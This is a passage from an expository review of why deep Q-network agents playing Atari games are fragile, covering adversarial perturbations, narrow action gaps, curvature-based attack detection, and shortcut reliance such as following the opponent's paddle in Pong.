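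Wallace's objection would apply here too, since the DQN's own choices replace correct labels and the new network might just be copying the DQN. Repeating the experiment with masks like those of Tekgul and Asokan, which work on only one network, would help separate the explanations. If the new network learned nothing from those masks but learned to play from ordinary perturbations, the feature view would have the same kind of support for DQNs that it has for image classifiers.

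## The view that flips come from narrow value gaps and unsmooth functions

If a new network learned nothing useful from a DQN's perturbed frames, something other than features of the game would have to explain the DQN's fragility. Researchers have proposed several partial explanations. A DQN adds up thousands of inputs, so many faint changes can combine into a noticeable change in a Q-value. The Q-values of the two best moves are often so close that a small change reverses their order. Training also does little to limit how steeply the Q-values vary near the training frames.

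A formula connects these parts. Suppose the Q-values are exactly linear near a frame $x$, and $b$ is a rival to the greedy action $a^*$. The smallest change per pixel that brings $b$ level is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{Q(x,a^*) - Q(x,b)}{\sum_i \left| \dfrac{\partial Q(x,a^*)}{\partial x_i} - \dfrac{\partial Q(x,b)}{\partial x_i} \right|}$$

The numerator is the lead of $a^*$ over $b$, which is the action gap when $b$ ranks second. The denominator measures how steeply that lead changes with the pixels. A narrow lead or a steep slope makes a flip easy. A brittle feature learned from the game is only one possible cause of a steep slope.

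### Many faint changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation concerns the slope. If all 28,224 inputs have equal weight, a change aligned with the weights has 168 times the effect of random noise of the same strength.

An aligned change of 0.001 per pixel can erase a lead of 0.04 between two moves even if the weights are only 0.0014. Turning one pixel from black to white would then shift the lead by just 0.0014, so no single pixel matters much.

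Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds most to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger. In Pong, the faint pattern could decide which move gets the highest value, even though the ball and paddles would be as bright as before.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks share linear models' weakness to adversarial perturbations because designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. One of its experiments also counts against the idea that the weakness comes from each network's own random quirks. Averaging the outputs of twelve handwritten-digit classifiers should have cancelled such quirks, but perturbations computed on just one of them still made the group misclassify 87.9 per cent of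 the images, compared with 91.1 per cent for perturbations aimed at the whole group.

### Why the best two moves are so close

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) analyzes what the action gap implies when Q-values are inaccurate and there are two possible moves. If each estimate is off by at most $e$, the network picks the better move whenever the true gap exceeds $2e$, because the errors are too small to reverse the order. If the gap is smaller, the network may pick the worse move, but that move's true value is at most $2e$ lower.

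Farahmand wanted to explain why programs often play almost perfectly while their Q-values are still far from correct. By the same reasoning, an attacker can change a program's action without making its Q-values badly wrong, as long as the perturbation changes which action has the highest value.

Value gaps in Atari games tend to be narrow. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap* that a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second and a program usually chooses a move every four frames, so a single choice has little effect on the game. The definition of a Q-value narrows the gap further because it assumes good play afterwards, so a step in the wrong direction lowers the value only slightly if the next step corrects it.

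Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a double DQN trained on Seaquest had an average action gap of roughly 0.04 across the states it visited, while the average state value was about 15. With a gap of that size, lowering the best move's Q-value by slightly more than 0.02 and raising the second-best's by the same amount would swap their order. Each of those changes is less than 0.15 per cent of the average state value.

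Part of this closeness probably comes from the controls. Seaquest has 18 moves, made up of nine moves, each with and without "fire". When firing makes no difference, the two best moves may be near-duplicates.

The comparison with 15 also makes flips look easier than they are. A perturbation that lowers every Q-value by 1 leaves the order of the moves unchanged. An ordinary DQN computes all its Q-values from the same last hidden layer, so a perturbation may well shift them together to some extent. A flip depends on how far the perturbation shifts the difference between two moves' Q-values, which the slope in the formula measures.

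Wang and colleagues designed their dueling network partly to address the narrow value gap. One branch estimates the value of the state, and the other estimates how much better or worse each move is than the average move. Only the second branch affects the order of the moves. They say this makes the network robust to reorderings caused by small amounts of noise in the training updates.

The dueling design doesn't seem to protect against computed perturbations. Li and colleagues attacked networks that combined it with double DQN, and the networks' Pong score fell from 21 points to −21. So having to represent a small difference on top of a large value is unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse.

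### Whether wider gaps would help

Bellemare and colleagues changed the training rule to widen the gap. Their simplest version, advantage learning, lowers the training target for each move in proportion to how far that move already trails the best one:

$$\text{new target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \alpha\,\Big[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Nothing is subtracted from the best action's value, so it stays the same in the long run. If the network can represent the values exactly, the gap between the best action and each other action grows to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original size, or ten times when $\alpha = 0.9$.

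On 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than an ordinary DQN on 37 and lower on one. Bellemare and colleagues also confirmed that the value gaps were markedly wider in one recorded game of Space Invaders. They studied errors in learning and estimation, and didn't test adversarial perturbations.

Wider gaps may protect against an attacker less than these results suggest. If the new rule made every gap ten times as large on every frame, the slopes would also be ten times as steep. The two factors would cancel in the formula, and the same perturbation would still flip the move. A wider gap protects against errors of a fixed size, such as noise in the updates, but it protects against changes to the input only if the slope grows by a smaller factor than the gap. Attacking both kinds of network with perturbations of the same size would show whether the slope does.

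### How much a narrow-gap flip can cost

Narrow value gaps also limit the harm a flip can do, as Farahmand's analysis implies. In the driving game Enduro, an example from Wang and colleagues, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near, so a flip on an empty road does no harm.

Small losses can still add up over a game. The proof of Farahmand's main theorem uses the fact that the total loss is the discounted sum of what each wrong move gives up. Writing $Q^*$ for the true Q-values under perfect play and $a_t$ for the move taken in state $s_t$, the expected loss is

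$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

If a perturbed network took the second-best move at every step and each true gap were 0.04, the loss at γ = 0.99 would be 0.04 × 100 = 4. That is about a quarter of Seaquest's average state value of 15.

Actual losses have been larger than the average gap of 0.04 suggests. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, pushing a DQN off its greedy action cut its Seaquest score by 64 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different networks, the gaps are estimates, and a perturbed network may play something worse than its second choice. Pong is clearer evidence, because a network that goes from winning every point to losing every point must be making mistakes on frames where the choice of action matters.

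The timed attacks of Lin and colleagues, which aimed for the lowest-ranked move, support the same conclusion. Narrow gaps can explain why flips are so common, but many of those flips are harmless. Explaining the collapse in scores also requires slopes steep enough to overturn wide gaps.

### Frames that the game never produces

Steep slopes can survive training because training hardly ever tests for them. A DQN learns only from stored steps of past play, which never include a frame with a faint computed pattern across the background. Training therefore never calculates a prediction error for such a frame, and its Q-values come from weights fitted to other frames.

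Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. It assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35 per cent of them, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8 per cent. They conclude that such models behave reasonably only in a very thin region around their training data.

But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Adding random noise also creates frames that the game never produces, yet noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation hardly affects a DQN. The lack of training data explains why nothing prevents a steep slope, but it doesn't explain why the slope is steep in some directions and gentle in most.

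Training on random noise doesn't solve the problem either, at least for digit classifiers. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4 per cent of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Two networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, while training on computed perturbations reduced the error to 17.9 per cent. Random noise almost never aligns with the weights, so it rarely includes the changes that cause errors.

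Li and colleagues point out a further difficulty in training a DQN on perturbed frames. The training target depends on the reward and the next frame, but the game responds only to the true state, so nobody can observe what would have followed from a perturbed frame. They instead use the target from the unaltered frame, which assumes that both frames should have the same Q-values. That assumption is reasonable for an invisible change but not for a perturbation that adds a second ball to the image.

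### Average errors and largest errors

Li and colleagues also argue that training aimed at the correct Q-values produces fragile networks because it minimises the wrong summary of the errors. They published this explanation at a conference in 2024 and extended it in February 2025.

The relevant error is the prediction error that a DQN's training reduces, known as the Bellman error. A summary of these errors can use any power $p$:

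$$\lVert f \rVert_p = \Big(\int |f(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this adds up the sizes of all the errors, which amounts to judging the network by its average error. As $p$ grows, the largest errors count for more, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest counts. Li and colleagues treat ordinary DQN training as minimising the $p = 1$ version, weighted by how often the program makes each move in each state.

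A learned function can have a small average error and still be wrong close to every state. Suppose a state is a position between 0 and 1, and one of two moves is worth 1 more than the other everywhere. The function ranks the moves correctly except in 500 narrow spikes, spaced 0.002 apart and each 0.000002 wide. The spikes cover only 0.1 per cent of the positions, so the average error is tiny and the program almost always chooses the better move. But every position is within 0.001 of a spike, so an attacker who can shift the observed position by 0.001 can always cause a mistake.

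Li and colleagues prove that this can happen for every finite $p$. They construct an environment in which, however small the permitted error, some set of Q-values stays within it and is wrong on only a small share of states, yet an attacker can cause a mistake from almost every state. In the same environment, if the largest error is small enough, this can't happen, and only a share of about 2ε of the states is vulnerable, where ε is the size of the perturbation. Farahmand's threshold helps explain why. An error below half the gap between two moves' values can't reverse their order, so only states near a border where the best move really changes remain exposed.

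Since the true Q-values are unknown, a training method has to control them through the Bellman error. For the largest errors, a standard argument gives

$$\max |Q - Q^*| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max |\text{Bellman error}|$$

With γ at 0.99, the factor is 100. To guarantee that every Q-value in Seaquest was within 0.02 (half the average gap) of its true value, the Bellman error would have to stay below 0.0002 everywhere. Training is unlikely to achieve that, although a network could be robust without meeting this worst-case bound.

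The theory depends on several assumptions:

- **The perturbation leaves the truly best move unchanged.** This suits invisible changes, and it excludes attacks that draw new objects.
- **Ties for the best move are rare.** That is doubtful for Atari games, since adding "fire" in Pong usually makes no difference. Flips between tied moves cost nothing, though, so this matters more for the theorem than for the score.
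- **Training visits every state and move with some positive probability.** Li and colleagues justify this by the random moves that a DQN makes during training. Random moves can reach unusual positions, but they can't produce a frame with a computed pattern on it.

The main limitation is that the central theorem proves only that fragile solutions exist. It shows that a small average error allows the spikes, but not that training creates them. Li and colleagues don't explain how networks become vulnerable and leave that question to future work on feature learning, so their theory competes less directly with Korkmaz's explanation than it first seems to. They also prove a parallel result for methods that train move probabilities, so the theory alone doesn't explain why Huang and colleagues found DQNs more fragile than networks trained by such methods.

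Their experiments only partly support the theory. They trained DQNs with a loss that finds the worst perturbation of each frame and gives extra weight to the frames with the largest errors. When they weighted all frames equally instead, the network still scored 20.7 in Pong under attack. Most of the protection in Pong therefore seems to come from removing large errors close to each frame, not from concentrating on the worst frames. This fits the idea that the network's function has spikes, but penalising errors on perturbed frames would also discourage the network from using brittle features.

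### Curvature around a perturbed frame

The spikes in this theory are very different from the straight slopes of the linear explanation. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023), which sought a way to tell perturbed frames from ordinary ones during play, provides evidence about the shape of the function in double DQNs.

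Their simpler test adds slight random noise to a frame and measures the change in the loss $J$, which grows as the network's preference for its current greedy action weakens. If $J$ were linear at that scale, the changes would average out to zero on both ordinary and perturbed frames. The averages differed enough for the test to tell the two apart moderately well, so the linear approximation fails.

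The better test measures how far it fails. It takes a small step η along the signs of the slopes, as the fast gradient sign method does, and compares the new loss with the linear prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

A value of zero means the prediction was exact. On ordinary frames, the values were close together and generally negative, which means the loss rose by less than its slope predicted. On perturbed frames, the values were clearly higher.

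If every Q-value were linear in the pixels and $J$ came from their softmax shares, the loss could only curve upwards and $\mathcal{L}$ could never be negative. The negative values must therefore come from nonlinearity inside the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* likewise found that an image and its perturbed version lie on different linear pieces of a classifier. The linear calculation still explains why aligned changes have a much larger effect than noise, but it can't give the exact size of the effect.

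Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain the difference between the two kinds of frame by how each arises. Training adjusts the network's weights across all the frames it visits, whereas an attacker searches for the best altered version of one particular frame. Suppose the search minimises a loss $J$ for some target move plus a penalty $D$ for distance from the original frame. At a minimum, the combined function can't curve downwards in any direction. If the penalty's upward curvature is at most $c$, the downward curvature of $J$ can't exceed $c$ either:

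$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla_s^2 J\big) \ge -c$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the curvature in the direction that bends downwards most. No such limit applies to an ordinary frame. Real attacks don't always reach a minimum, and several minimise something else, but the measured values had the predicted pattern for all six attacks tested.

The table gives the range of detection rates over seven Atari games, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary frames raise a false alarm.

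| Attack | Detected by the noise test (per cent) | Detected by the curvature test (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 41–99 | 99–100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12–79 | 71–99 |
| Elastic-net | 21–74 | 69–94 |
| Carlini–Wagner, designed to evade the test | 10–62 | 38–85 |

For the last row, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen added the curvature test's measure to the quantity that the attacker minimises, and allowed the attack to lose at most a tenth of its effect on the score. The test then caught only 38 per cent of the perturbed frames in Seaquest. The attacker can partly hide the curvature, but this makes the perturbation less effective.

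The results support the view that the learned function has a different shape around adversarial inputs, but they don't favour this view over the explanation that attacks exploit non-robust features. A perturbation that reversed a non-robust feature would also come from a search around a single frame, so the test should flag it just as readily.

### Why one direction works on many frames

Narrow value gaps and unsmooth functions can explain why a flip is possible near almost any frame. They less easily explain why one direction often works on many frames and pushes the network towards the same move. Korkmaz's most convincing evidence of this comes from JamesBond. If the Q-values just had narrow gaps and irregular spikes, each frame would have its own nearest spike, and there would be no obvious reason for the flips to share a direction or a move.

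The linear explanation can answer part of this objection. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the starting point, so a direction that works on one input should work on others. They didn't train any game-playing networks, but the fixed patterns of Tekgul and Marchal fit that prediction. A network's preference for one output also doesn't have to reflect anything in the input. When the digit classifier wrongly classified pure noise as a digit, it labelled the noise 5 in 45.3 per cent of cases and never 8. A similar classifier for small photographs labelled 49.7 per cent of its false positives as frogs. A DQN might also default to one move when an input is far enough from its training data, although the noise in these tests was much stronger than an invisible perturbation.

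Transfer between networks has a similar explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. They computed perturbations on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear one as well. When both networks were wrong, their answers matched 84.6 per cent of the time. On this account, two Pong networks should share sensitive directions because they have learned similar weights from the same game.

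The explanation is weakest when the games differ. A network trained on CrazyClimber has no obvious reason to acquire the same weights as one trained on another game, yet adversarial directions carried over between games. Korkmaz interprets the shared directions as a sign that the networks learn an approximately linear structure. That is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' account of a single network, and even with the curvature measurements, since a function can bend locally while the same broad directions dominate across many frames. But it does not explain where the common structure comes from. Someone who rejects shared brittle features has to attribute it to the networks' design, the way they process frames, or visible objects such as small bright spots that matter in many games.

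## The view that networks rely on visible shortcuts

A DQN may also go wrong because it relies on a visible shortcut, such as a large, clear object that always moves together with the one that matters. Researchers test for this by changing the game so that the two no longer move together. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which alters the network's input but leaves the game unchanged, these tests change the game itself and show it to the network accurately.

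### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the clearest example while building a different kind of agent, described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and calculate relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. They then pick a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

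This works because the opponent follows the ball with only a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle on every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996. If the ball spends equal time at every height, the opponent's paddle typically gives the ball's height to within about 4 pixels, which is small compared with the agent's own 16-pixel paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

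The researchers then tested ordinary networks that play from pixels, trained mainly with PPO. These networks won the normal game by an average of 16.4 points. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, their scores fell to the level of random play. In an appendix, the researchers report the same failure in DQNs: one that easily beat the opponent in the normal game couldn't return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

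Importance maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, had shown no sign of a problem. For both PPO networks and DQNs, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

The opponent's paddle is part of the game's causal structure, and a good player might well aim away from it. The fault lies in using it to find the ball. Hiding the opponent prevents both uses, so the collapse could in principle come from losing information that the network needed for aiming. But playing Pong well doesn't require seeing the opponent. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for those that had it, and they could also play when the opponent was hidden. They won by hitting steep shots that are hard for the opponent to reach.

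### Simpler versions of familiar games

A failure in one game with one odd opponent might be a special case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across the Atari games. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites selected values in the console's memory while a game runs. For instance, it can make Pong's opponent lazy. It reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory, and while the ball is moving toward the agent, it keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still until the agent has hit the ball.

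Most of the changes make a game easier, and the argument depends on this because failure at a harder game may only show a lack of skill. A network that fails at an easier game must have been using something that the change removed or disturbed. Blüml and colleagues took networks trained only on the normal games and tested them on 32 variants of 17 games, with 30 plays of each. Of the six training methods, DQN and its relatives C51, i-DQN and M-DQN learn values, while PPO and IMPALA learn move probabilities.

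To check that the variants were easier, the researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. The main text gives 134 in one place, without explaining the difference, but 128 in another, so this report uses 128, or between eight and nine people per game on average. Each person practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variant for 15.

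The table compares DQNs with people on eight of the 15 variants.

| Game and change | DQN, normal | DQN, changed | People, normal | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 | 4 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 92 | −2 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
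| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| StarGunner: mountains removed | 59,269 | 50,838 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

People did better on 13 of the 15 variants. The exceptions were BankHeist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranges the maze. The DQN lost most of its score on seven of the eight variants in the table, and the other value-based networks had similar trouble. In Pong with the lazy opponent, i-DQN's score fell from 19 to −18 and M-DQN's from 20 to −16.

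(The DQN's score of 0 in Freeway comes with a confidence interval of 1 to 13, so one of these must be a misprint. Either way, the network did far worse than its normal 27.)

### How far the human comparison goes

The human study supports the claim that most of these variants are easier. It is weaker evidence that people adapt where networks can't, partly because the people were beginners. The study measures the change in performance by subtracting the score of a random player from each result:

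$$\text{change} = \frac{(\text{changed} - \text{random}) - (\text{normal} - \text{random})}{\lvert\,\text{normal} - \text{random}\,\rvert}$$

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. By this formula, people improved by 55 per cent and the DQN lost 86 per cent, but they ended up fairly close, at −12.2 and −15. People had scored poorly to begin with, so their scores could not fall much. In Space Invaders, the DQN still outscored people after losing nearly nine-tenths of its points.

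The order of play also favours the human players. Everyone played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, so part of the improvement may be ordinary learning. People could also read about the change beforehand. In Freeway, for example, players learn from the sample instructions that all the cars have stopped, which makes it much easier to decide when to cross.

Other networks provide better evidence that the lazy-opponent variant is winnable. IMPALA scored 9 in the normal game and 6 in the changed one. PPO agents whose input shows the objects with the background removed went from 18 to 12. A player that followed the ball would be unlikely to fall to −15.

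Some of the other variants test something other than reliance on a shortcut. Kangaroo's official goal is to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but an agent can collect more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues report that trained networks tend to do this. When the experimenter removes the monkeys, a network that learned to punch them has nothing left to score from. Its failure shows that it didn't learn the designers' intended goal, but its Q-values may still have depended on a real cause of reward, since punching monkeys did earn points.

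The Freeway results are harder to interpret. In the variant from the table, IMPALA crossed the road 35 times while the value-based networks hardly crossed. HackAtari has another variant with stopped cars, labelled "edge", which presumably parks them at the sides of the screen. In that variant, M-DQN scored 40 and C51 scored 34, both better than in the normal game, while the DQN scored 6 and IMPALA 11. Perhaps some of these networks wait whenever a car is close, whether or not it is moving. Cars never stop in the normal game, so closeness would be an adequate cue in training, but a network that used it would wait forever beside a parked car. The scores could equally come from networks that behave erratically when the traffic looks unusual, with different networks doing so in each arrangement of cars.

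### Unfamiliar pictures

The Pong result has the same ambiguity as the Freeway result. No Pong network is trained on frames with only one paddle, so even if a DQN locates the ball directly, removing a paddle could change its hidden-layer activations and distort its Q-values. Its score would then collapse just as it would if the network had been following the opponent.

DQNs can fail even when a change removes no obvious cue. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, earns reward for each new segment and avoids five enemies. They trained a double DQN with the dueling architecture, always from the same starting position. They then filled in one segment before the game began, which if anything brings the player closer to finishing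 the level. In their opening example, the reward fell to about a tenth of normal.

They then tested several kinds of change systematically. The network did worst when they filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the network had completed a segment. Other networks trained on these two versions reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal score, so the altered games were quite playable.

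Witty and colleagues also checked the Q-values themselves. They compared the network's estimate of a state's value with the discounted reward that it went on to collect:

$$\text{value error}(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

In the normal game, these errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In the altered games, the network consistently predicted more reward than it earned, and the overestimates were largest where it played worst. This is direct evidence that the Q-values no longer tracked what would bring reward.

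Witty and colleagues measured how far the activity of the network's last hidden layer in each altered state was from its activity in states from training. The distances were greatest for the changes that did the most harm. The network was producing activity unlike anything in its training, which favours unfamiliarity as the explanation. If it had been following a familiar cue to the wrong place, its activity might have stayed close to that seen in training.

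Starting each training game with 50 random moves gave the network more varied experience and nearly doubled the reward it collected across the altered conditions. This also fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. The enemies in this version of Amidar follow a fixed timetable, so the network could have used the pattern of filled segments in ordinary play to track time and predict where the enemies were about to be. Filling in a segment by hand would make that timing wrong, and random opening moves would make it less reliable during training.

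### What the motionless opponent adds

The lazy version of Pong partly answers this objection. Both paddles are on the screen with their usual shapes and colours, and the opponent stands at a height where the network has often seen it. DQNs still didn't play normally against the lazy opponent, which suggests that the missing paddle wasn't the only reason they failed in the hidden-opponent test.

The objection remains because the combination of positions is still new. In ordinary play, the opponent is rarely far from the ball's height, and it doesn't stand still while the ball rises or falls. Any experiment that separates the ball from the paddle must break a correlation of 0.996, and almost any frame that does so will be unlike the training frames.

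Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong shortcut as previously unknown, but Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already suspected it in a version of Pong that they wrote themselves. They trained networks against an opponent that always followed the ball, as Atari's does, and the networks often reached 21 points and won. The same networks did no better than random against people, or against an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved up or down at random. These tests used a more natural picture than the later ones, with the opponent's paddle visible and moving the whole time, so a missing or frozen object cannot explain the failure.

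However, Neuwirth and Riley did not use DQNs. Their networks were small, had no convolutional layers, and learned move probabilities from the difference between successive frames. Random jitter also looks different from smooth pursuit in such an input. Still, the losses to human opponents are hard to explain as a reaction to a strange image, since a person's paddle moves in fairly ordinary ways.

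The DQN evidence lacks a control, a change that makes the picture equally strange but leaves the suspected cue alone. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) ran one in Breakout in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten networks with each of four methods, all with the same architecture, and traced each network's output back to the pixels to measure how much of it depended on each object. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of the total in networks trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a close relative, compared with about 20 per cent in those trained with PPO or A2C.

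Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQNs and QR-DQNs lost nearly all their score, while the PPO and A2C networks played as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, and no network's score changed measurably. So whether a DQN collapses depends on which part of the screen changes.

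Hitting a brick in Breakout earns a reward, but the brick's colour doesn't affect the reward used in training, which counts every gain as +1. A network that fails when the colour changes must have learned Q-values that depend on the bricks' appearance. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference between methods to the memory of past play that DQNs learn from. The comparison shows that networks with the same architecture can learn the same game but depend on different objects.

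HackAtari reports a conflicting result for almost the same change. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN scored 144, compared with 123 normally, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. The choice of colour may explain the disagreement. DQNs receive greyscale frames, so a new colour matters only if it changes the brightness, and a red about as bright as the original bricks would hardly alter the input. The networks also came from different training runs, and the HackAtari DQN may have depended less on the bricks.

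A better test for Pong would be to track where the DQN moves its paddle. If it uses the opponent to find the ball, its paddle should line up with the opponent's, and should follow when an experimenter moves the opponent up by 20 pixels. If the DQN fails only because the game looks unfamiliar, its errors should have no particular direction. Final scores can't distinguish these explanations, but a record of paddle positions from the lazy-opponent games might. The test is easier to run now that there are editable versions of Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built JAXtari partly for such experiments, and they repeat the conclusion that networks can fail when a game gets easier for people.

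SCoBots certainly rely on the opponent, because the rule is visible in their decision tree. DQNs most likely do too, since they fail both when the opponent is hidden and when it is motionless, and Neuwirth and Riley's networks gave a similar result. But the evidence for DQNs consists of low scores, which alone can't rule out that a network locates the ball correctly and fails for some other reason.

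### How much a Pong DQN represents about the ball

In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the ball's path in Pong can be recovered from inside the network. They compared a standard DQN, trained for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent, with DQNs trained by self-play, in which a network plays against earlier versions of itself. They used the 512 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to fit a linear formula predicting the height at which the ball would arrive on the network's side, up to 30 steps ahead.

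| Training | Mean squared error | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in opponent | 277 | 0.41 |
| Self-play against a pool of recent versions | 212 | 0.55 |
| Self-play against the previous version only | 202 | 0.57 |

The typical error was about 17 pixels for the standard DQN and 14 for the best self-play network, on a court 82 pixels high. The R² values imply that always guessing the average height would give a squared error of about 470, or 22 pixels. Compared with that baseline, the formula recovers rather little about the ball's destination from the standard DQN. All three networks look much better against random guessing, for which He and colleagues report a squared error of about 1,600.

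This is consistent with the shortcut account but doesn't prove it. A network that used the opponent's height to keep level with the ball wouldn't need to work out where the ball would land, but neither would a network that followed the ball itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that the information might also be present in a form that a linear formula can't extract. All three networks had nontrivial information about the ball's destination, so it would be too strong to say that any of them ignored the ball.

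The same study found that a new opponent trained specifically against the standard DQN was winning almost every point within about a million steps, and that the later self-play networks beat the DQN by around 20 points. To explain these losses, He and colleagues point to the "kill shot" the DQN had perfected, a shot towards the top or bottom of the court that the built-in opponent can't return. That shot depends on a real weakness in the training opponent, so it is part of what causes reward in that game. A DQN that used the opponent as a guide would also do badly against self-play opponents, because they don't chase the ball as the built-in one does. But even a DQN that always knew where the ball was could lose to better opponents because its one good shot no longer works.

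### Why training would favour the wrong object

If DQNs follow the opponent's paddle, it is probably because the ball is hard to detect. The paddle is many times larger and gives almost the same information.

Several results fit this explanation. Neuwirth and Riley tripled the ball's diameter, on the theory that a network would need the opponent's paddle less as a guide if the ball were easier to see. The resulting network outplayed all their others and could compete with people. Removing the background also makes the ball easier to see, and the PPO agents that received such input were the ones that kept 12 points against the lazy opponent. Delfosse and colleagues instead gave SCoBots extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and the agents learned to play without relying on the opponent.

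Giving an agent the objects directly isn't enough to prevent it from relying on shortcuts. The original SCoBots had the ball's exact coordinates and still learned to use the opponent. In the wider HackAtari tests, agents that work with objects coped well with colour changes but lost much of their score under many rule changes. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes HackAtari variants in its evaluation of agents trained on 13 games.

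### Visible shortcuts and invisible perturbations

Faint perturbations move neither the opponent's paddle nor the ball, so a visible shortcut doesn't explain why they work. Even if the shortcut account of Pong is right, DQNs that collapse under such perturbations must have another weakness, either brittle features or Q-values that change too steeply with the pixels.

The two faults can also occur separately. In the terms that Ilyas and colleagues use for image classifiers, the paddle's height would be a robust feature, because it predicts reward and a small perturbation can't reverse that relationship. But a DQN that relies on the paddle's height to find the ball could withstand every small perturbation and still miss the ball when the opponent stops chasing it.

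## Whether sensitive pixels are the ones that decide the game

The three explanations imply different things about the pixels to which a DQN is sensitive. If the network has learned brittle features, those pixels carry faint patterns that correlated with reward in training. If flips come from narrow value gaps and a function that isn't smooth, the pixels may carry no information about the game. If the network relies on a visible shortcut, the pixels should belong to an object that correlates with what matters in the game, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. Korkmaz has published two ways of mapping the sensitive pixels, and both raise the question of whether anything at those pixels determines the reward.

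### Blanking one pixel at a time

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, mapped double DQNs by blanking each pixel in turn. Write $Z_{i,j}(s)$ for the frame $s$ with the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ set to 0, which is black. The map adds up this quantity over the frames of play:

$$K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q\Big(s,\; \arg\max_a Q\big(Z_{i,j}(s),a\big)\Big)$$

Both Q-values in the subtraction are computed on the intact frame. The blanked frame only determines which move goes into the second term. $K$ is therefore the drop in Q-value, as estimated on the intact frame, from switching to the move the network ranks highest when the pixel is blanked. In this made-up example, the network chooses among three moves.

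| Pixel blanked | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Move chosen | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 | up | – |
| A | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.40 | up | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | up | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | stay | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | down | 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 |

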